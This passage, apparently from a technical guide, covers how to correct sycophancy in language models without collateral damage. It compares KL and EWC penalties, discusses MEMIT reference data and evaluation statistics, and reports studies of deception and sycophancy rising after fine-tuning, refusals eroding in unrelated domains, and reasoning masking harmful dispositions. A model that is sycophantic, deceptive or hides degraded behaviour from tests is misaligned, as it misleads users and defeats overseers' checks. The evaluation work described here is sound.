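For a single correction, when the protected prompts are available, a KL penalty on those prompts is the better first choice. It avoids the errors of the Fisher approximation and requires only modest extra compute. In the few available tests, EWC has tended to reduce new learning more for the same protection. A developer could still add a stored Fisher matrix to cover old data that are no longer available.

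## What should be protected, and how should damage be measured?

A KL penalty and a Fisher matrix both protect only behaviour that the protected data exercise. If an input feature is zero on every protected prompt, the weights applied to it have Fisher values of zero, and training can change them without penalty. For example, a thousand geography questions without citations would not protect the weights applied to a feature that is active only when a user cites a source.

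### Choosing the data chooses the metric

The clearest evidence comes from factual edits. MEMIT and AlphaEdit measure change with the input half of K-FAC, the matrix $A$, which researchers usually compute on Wikipedia. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, prove that adding the output half, $S$, would make no difference to an editor that fixes the new outputs exactly. Such an editor requires a layer to add the outputs $R$ for the inputs $K$ of the edited facts, at the lowest cost:

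$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \mathrm{tr}\big(S\,\Delta W A\,\Delta W^\top\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta W K = R .$$

The solution does not contain $S$:

$$\Delta W^\star = R\,(K^\top A^{-1} K)^{-1} K^\top A^{-1}.$$

To see why, write any other permitted change as $\Delta W^\star + E$. Both changes meet the requirement, so $EK = 0$. Expanding the cost gives the cost of $\Delta W^\star$, the cost of $E$, which is never negative, and a cross term,

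$$2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(S R\,(K^\top A^{-1}K)^{-1}(EK)^\top\big) = 0 .$$

So no permitted change has a smaller penalty than $\Delta W^\star$, whatever $S$ is, although others can tie with it if $S$ has zero eigenvalues. The requirement fixes the layer's outputs for the edited facts but leaves open which input features carry the change, and that depends on $A$. The proof does not extend to a correction trained on a loss, because many outputs can lower a loss and $S$ then affects which of them training reaches.

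Suppose a layer has one input feature for encyclopaedic prose and one for program code, with average squared activations of 100 and 1 on Wikipedia. An edit must raise an output by 1 on a prompt where both features equal 1. The formula changes the prose weight by about 0.01 and the code weight by about 0.99. With reference text that uses both features equally, it changes each weight by 0.5. Both edits raise the output by 1, but the one based on Wikipedia disturbs code about twice as much.

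Kwon and colleagues compared reference texts on OLMo-2-7B, a model whose training data are public. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, it solved 35.2% of school mathematics problems when $A$ came from Wikipedia and 48.5% when $A$ came from the model's own pretraining mix. On a test of 164 coding problems, the scores were 14.0% and 23.8%. But Wikipedia text from a different collection gave 23.2% on the coding test, so the variety of the pretraining mix can't explain most of that gain. Variety does seem to matter for mathematics, where the other Wikipedia text gave only 37.8%.

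Few developers have a model's training data, so Moir has the model write the reference text. Each of the 100,000 passages begins with one random token, because chat models given only a start marker tend to open with phrases like "Certainly!". After AlphaEdit applied 20,000 edits together, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on school mathematics when this text was the reference and 10.9% when Wikipedia was.

These experiments cover factual edits to chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and they don't test refusals or sycophancy. As with replay, the developer has to add the conversations most at risk separately. Those conversations also need their own budget, because an average budget leaves rare prompts unprotected.

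### When the protected data defend the heuristic

A set of protected conversations can also hinder the correction. Suppose an assistant has two weights, $a$, which makes it agree with whatever the user asserts, and $b$, which represents its own knowledge. The log-odds of agreeing are $a + b$ when the user's claim is true and $a - b$ when it is false. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the assistant agrees with 95% of true claims and 73% of false ones. Moving to $a = 0$ and $b = 3$ would be an ideal correction, because it would keep agreement with true claims at 95% and reduce agreement with false ones to 5%.

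Suppose the developer protects only conversations in which the user is right. Both weights have the same slope there, so

$$F = 0.045\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The full Fisher matrix gives the ideal correction zero penalty, because the fall in $a$ and the rise in $b$ cancel. A KL penalty also allows it. The diagonal ignores this cancellation and gives a penalty of 0.18 nats. Because of this penalty, training with EWC at $\lambda = 100$ settles where the assistant still agrees with 67% of false claims, even though correcting the heuristic doesn't require changing any protected answer.

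If $b$ can't rise, perhaps because the model doesn't know the relevant facts, all three constraints resist the correction. Lowering $a$ alone really would reduce agreement with true claims.

Protecting conversations in which the assistant agreed with a false claim is worse, because the correction is supposed to change exactly those answers. Even with the full matrix, the ideal move incurs a penalty of 1.6 nats on each of these answers.

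Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, found the same kind of conflict in image classifiers. They trained each network on a biased task, such as one where half the classes appeared mostly in greyscale, and then on an unbiased one. Methods that prevent forgetting, including EWC, generally carried more of the old bias into the new task than plain fine-tuning did, and the bias grew as the researchers tuned the methods to preserve more. Retraining the last layer on a small set of stored examples, balanced so that the biased feature no longer predicted the class, reduced the bias with at most a slight loss of accuracy.

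To sort a sycophantic assistant's conversations, the developer can first ask each question without the user's opinion, then add the opinion or some evidence. Ma and colleagues use a two-turn test like this to distinguish between yielding to pressure and revising an answer with good reason.

| Conversation | Original reply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| User says Canberra is Australia's capital, and the model also says so when asked neutrally | Agrees | Keep |
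| User states an obscure fact correctly but without evidence, and the model answers wrongly when asked neutrally | Agrees | Drop |
| User quotes a reliable reference that corrects the model | Accepts the correction | Keep |
| User quotes a reliable reference that corrects the model | Rejects the correction | Relabel |
| User says Sydney is Australia's capital | Disagrees | Keep |
| User says Sydney is Australia's capital | Agrees | Relabel |

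Relabelling a conversation means writing the right reply and moving the conversation to the correction data. The conversation can't stay in the Fisher calculation, because that calculation uses the original model's own answers and would protect the wrong reply.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that whether a revision is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right. In the obscure-fact case, the model had only the user's word to go on, so its agreement should be dropped even though the claim was true, because protecting that reply would protect deference to the user. They leave open how much weight a model should give to intermediate signals, such as a user's claimed expertise, and the developer has to decide that before sorting replies.

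The conversations with evidence should present it in more than one form. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when Ma and colleagues gave it a reference note, but 53.9% when they presented the same note as the user's own claim. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 53.7% to 40.0%. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since a user's unsourced statement is weaker evidence than a reference.

### Damage far from the target

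*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) trained models from two families to stop refusing requests in one domain and monitored refusals in seven. Refusals also became less common in some unrelated domains. Adding a small set of examples from the affected domains to the training largely restored refusals there, while refusals in the target domain stayed lower. Developers correcting a model that refuses too much could cause similar damage, and they can repair it this way only if they have checked the domains where it occurred.

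A single score for misconduct can miss such damage. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, with 3,202 test items. It compares each model before and after fine-tuning and leaves out items from the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate moves from $r$ to $r'$, the reported shift is

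$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r},$$

the share of the remaining room for misconduct that fine-tuning used up. A rise from 50% to 60% therefore counts as 0.2, and a rise from zero to 10% counts as 0.1.

They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and also gave each resulting model an overall rate, using eight questions common in this research. That rate tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on flawed mathematics had an average overall rate of 0.00, although deception had risen by 0.31. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so chance differences between runs could account for part of the variation.

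EMERGE also tracks coherence, refusals and ability, because a model that has become less capable can look misaligned. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift in misconduct, but it also lost 6.7 points of ability, which may explain some of the shift.

Reasoning can also hide damage. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. When the model reasoned before answering, training on up to three quarters harmful answers produced behaviour that looked the same as training on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A developer should test a corrected model both with and without reasoning if users can run it both ways.

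Superficial features of the training data can also distort the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on alternating risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky training hardly brought it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky training could misalign the model again. They used only one base model, but the lesson is easy to apply. If every correction example is a long disagreement and every protected example a short agreement, the model may learn the difference in length. The developer should match the two sets for length and format, and check whether reply length changed along with the behaviour.

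### What to test

A developer should finalize the test prompts before training and keep them out of both the correction data and the protected data. The developer needs four groups of test prompts.

Held-out targets show whether the correction worked beyond its training examples. For sycophancy, they should include new subjects, new wording and other kinds of pressure. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested their altered models on an unseen set of questions, on prompts from users who wanted a particular answer to be true, and on pushback after the model answered. They found no consistent evidence that deference on facts shares a mechanism with exaggerated praise of a user's work, so praise should be tested separately.

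Near neighbours are prompts that resemble the target but call for the old behaviour. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that when researchers make a model forget something, performance degrades most on the retained examples closest to it in the model's internal representation. Similarity of task may matter more than similarity of subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment spread readily to other subjects when the task stayed the same, but much less to other tasks, even in similar subjects. The best neighbours for a sycophancy correction are therefore conversations on many subjects in which a user rightly disputes an answer. Some should cover the same subjects as the correction, since protection in Azarbal and colleagues' tests mostly reached nearby topics.

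Distant behaviours need a profile like EMERGE's, with separate scores for general ability, refusal of harmful requests and acceptance of harmless ones.

The last group contains prompts on which the old answer was right, and the developer counts how many the corrected model now gets wrong. This count can overstate the damage because a model's answers vary between samples. Suppose the original model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. If the developer keeps the questions it got right once and asks them again, the same model will get about 20% of them wrong, even though its weights haven't changed. Kaplan addresses this with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the unchanged model to measure how much of the apparent damage is noise.

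A control helps separate the effects of the correction from the side effects of fine-tuning itself. EMERGE pairs most of its harmful datasets with a dataset that has the same prompts but good answers. The equivalent control for a correction is a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the correction prompts with the original model's replies.

### How much can a clean result rule out?

Suppose the corrected model passes all 300 prompts in a group. If its true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

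$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01 .$$

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble those in real use. Fifty questions with six wordings each give 300 prompts, but if the wordings of a question always succeed or fail together, the test has only 50 independent results and the limit is about 6%. Kaplan therefore treats the question, not the wording, as the unit of analysis.

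For comparisons between the old and new models, both should answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the paired error is smaller when the models' scores are positively correlated. Suppose the old model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the new one 780. Treated as separate samples, the drop of 2 points has a standard error of 1.8 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose that the correction broke 40 answers and fixed 20. With $b = 40$, $c = 20$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the paired standard error is

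$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = 0.0077,$$

or 0.8 points, and the drop is probably real. The paired count also reveals that the correction broke twice as many answers as the net score suggests.

Testing many behaviours makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed, eight independent tests at the 5% level still have a 34% chance of showing at least one significant change. A surprising result on one behaviour should be tested again with fresh prompts before anyone acts on it.

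### Comparing methods at equal correction

As with Thorne and Vlachos's fact-checkers, damage figures mean little unless the corrections are equally strong. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, faced a similar problem with methods for removing knowledge, some of which removed more while others retained more. They mixed each trained model with the original,

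$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta - \theta_0),$$

and adjusted $\alpha$ until the methods retained equally well. They could then compare removal alone.

To compare two correction methods, the developer can adjust them to the same level of correction and then compare the damage. Suppose method A cuts agreement with false claims from 70% to 10% and lowers accuracy on near neighbours by 6 points, while method B cuts agreement to 20% and lowers accuracy by 4 points. If mixing A's weights with the original weights until agreement rises to 20% reduces the accuracy loss to 3 points, A is the better method at that level. The quadratic formula predicts that keeping a fraction $\alpha = 0.8$ of A's weight change leaves 64% of the KL divergence, but the formula can fail for large changes, so the developer should measure the mixed model. The developer should choose $\alpha$ using one set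 of prompts and measure the damage on another.

The comparison should include plain fine-tuning, mixed back in the same way. If it causes no more damage than EWC at equal correction, the Fisher matrix hasn't helped. Each method should also get a similar number of trial settings and several training runs.

### After a series of corrections

Small losses from successive corrections add up. If each of five corrections lowers the score by 1 point, a test with a standard error of 0.8 points will usually miss a single 1-point loss, but the total loss of 5 points would be obvious. The developer should therefore compare the latest model with the original as well as with its predecessor.

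The tests also need to stay broad. Kwon and colleagues found that with Wikipedia as the reference text, Qwen3-8B kept its general knowledge near the starting level while its mathematics and coding collapsed. After 5,000 AlphaEdit edits made one at a time, it solved 0.2% of the mathematics problems with Wikipedia as the reference text and 56.6% with text it had generated itself. Lee and colleagues found that bias can also accumulate over a long series of tasks.

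With each new correction, developers should check again for the heuristics that earlier corrections removed. They also need to re-sort the protected conversations, because the model's replies have changed, and recompute the Fisher matrix from the newly sorted set. Some of the test prompts should be new each time, because choosing several corrections by their scores on the same prompts partly fits the model to those prompts.
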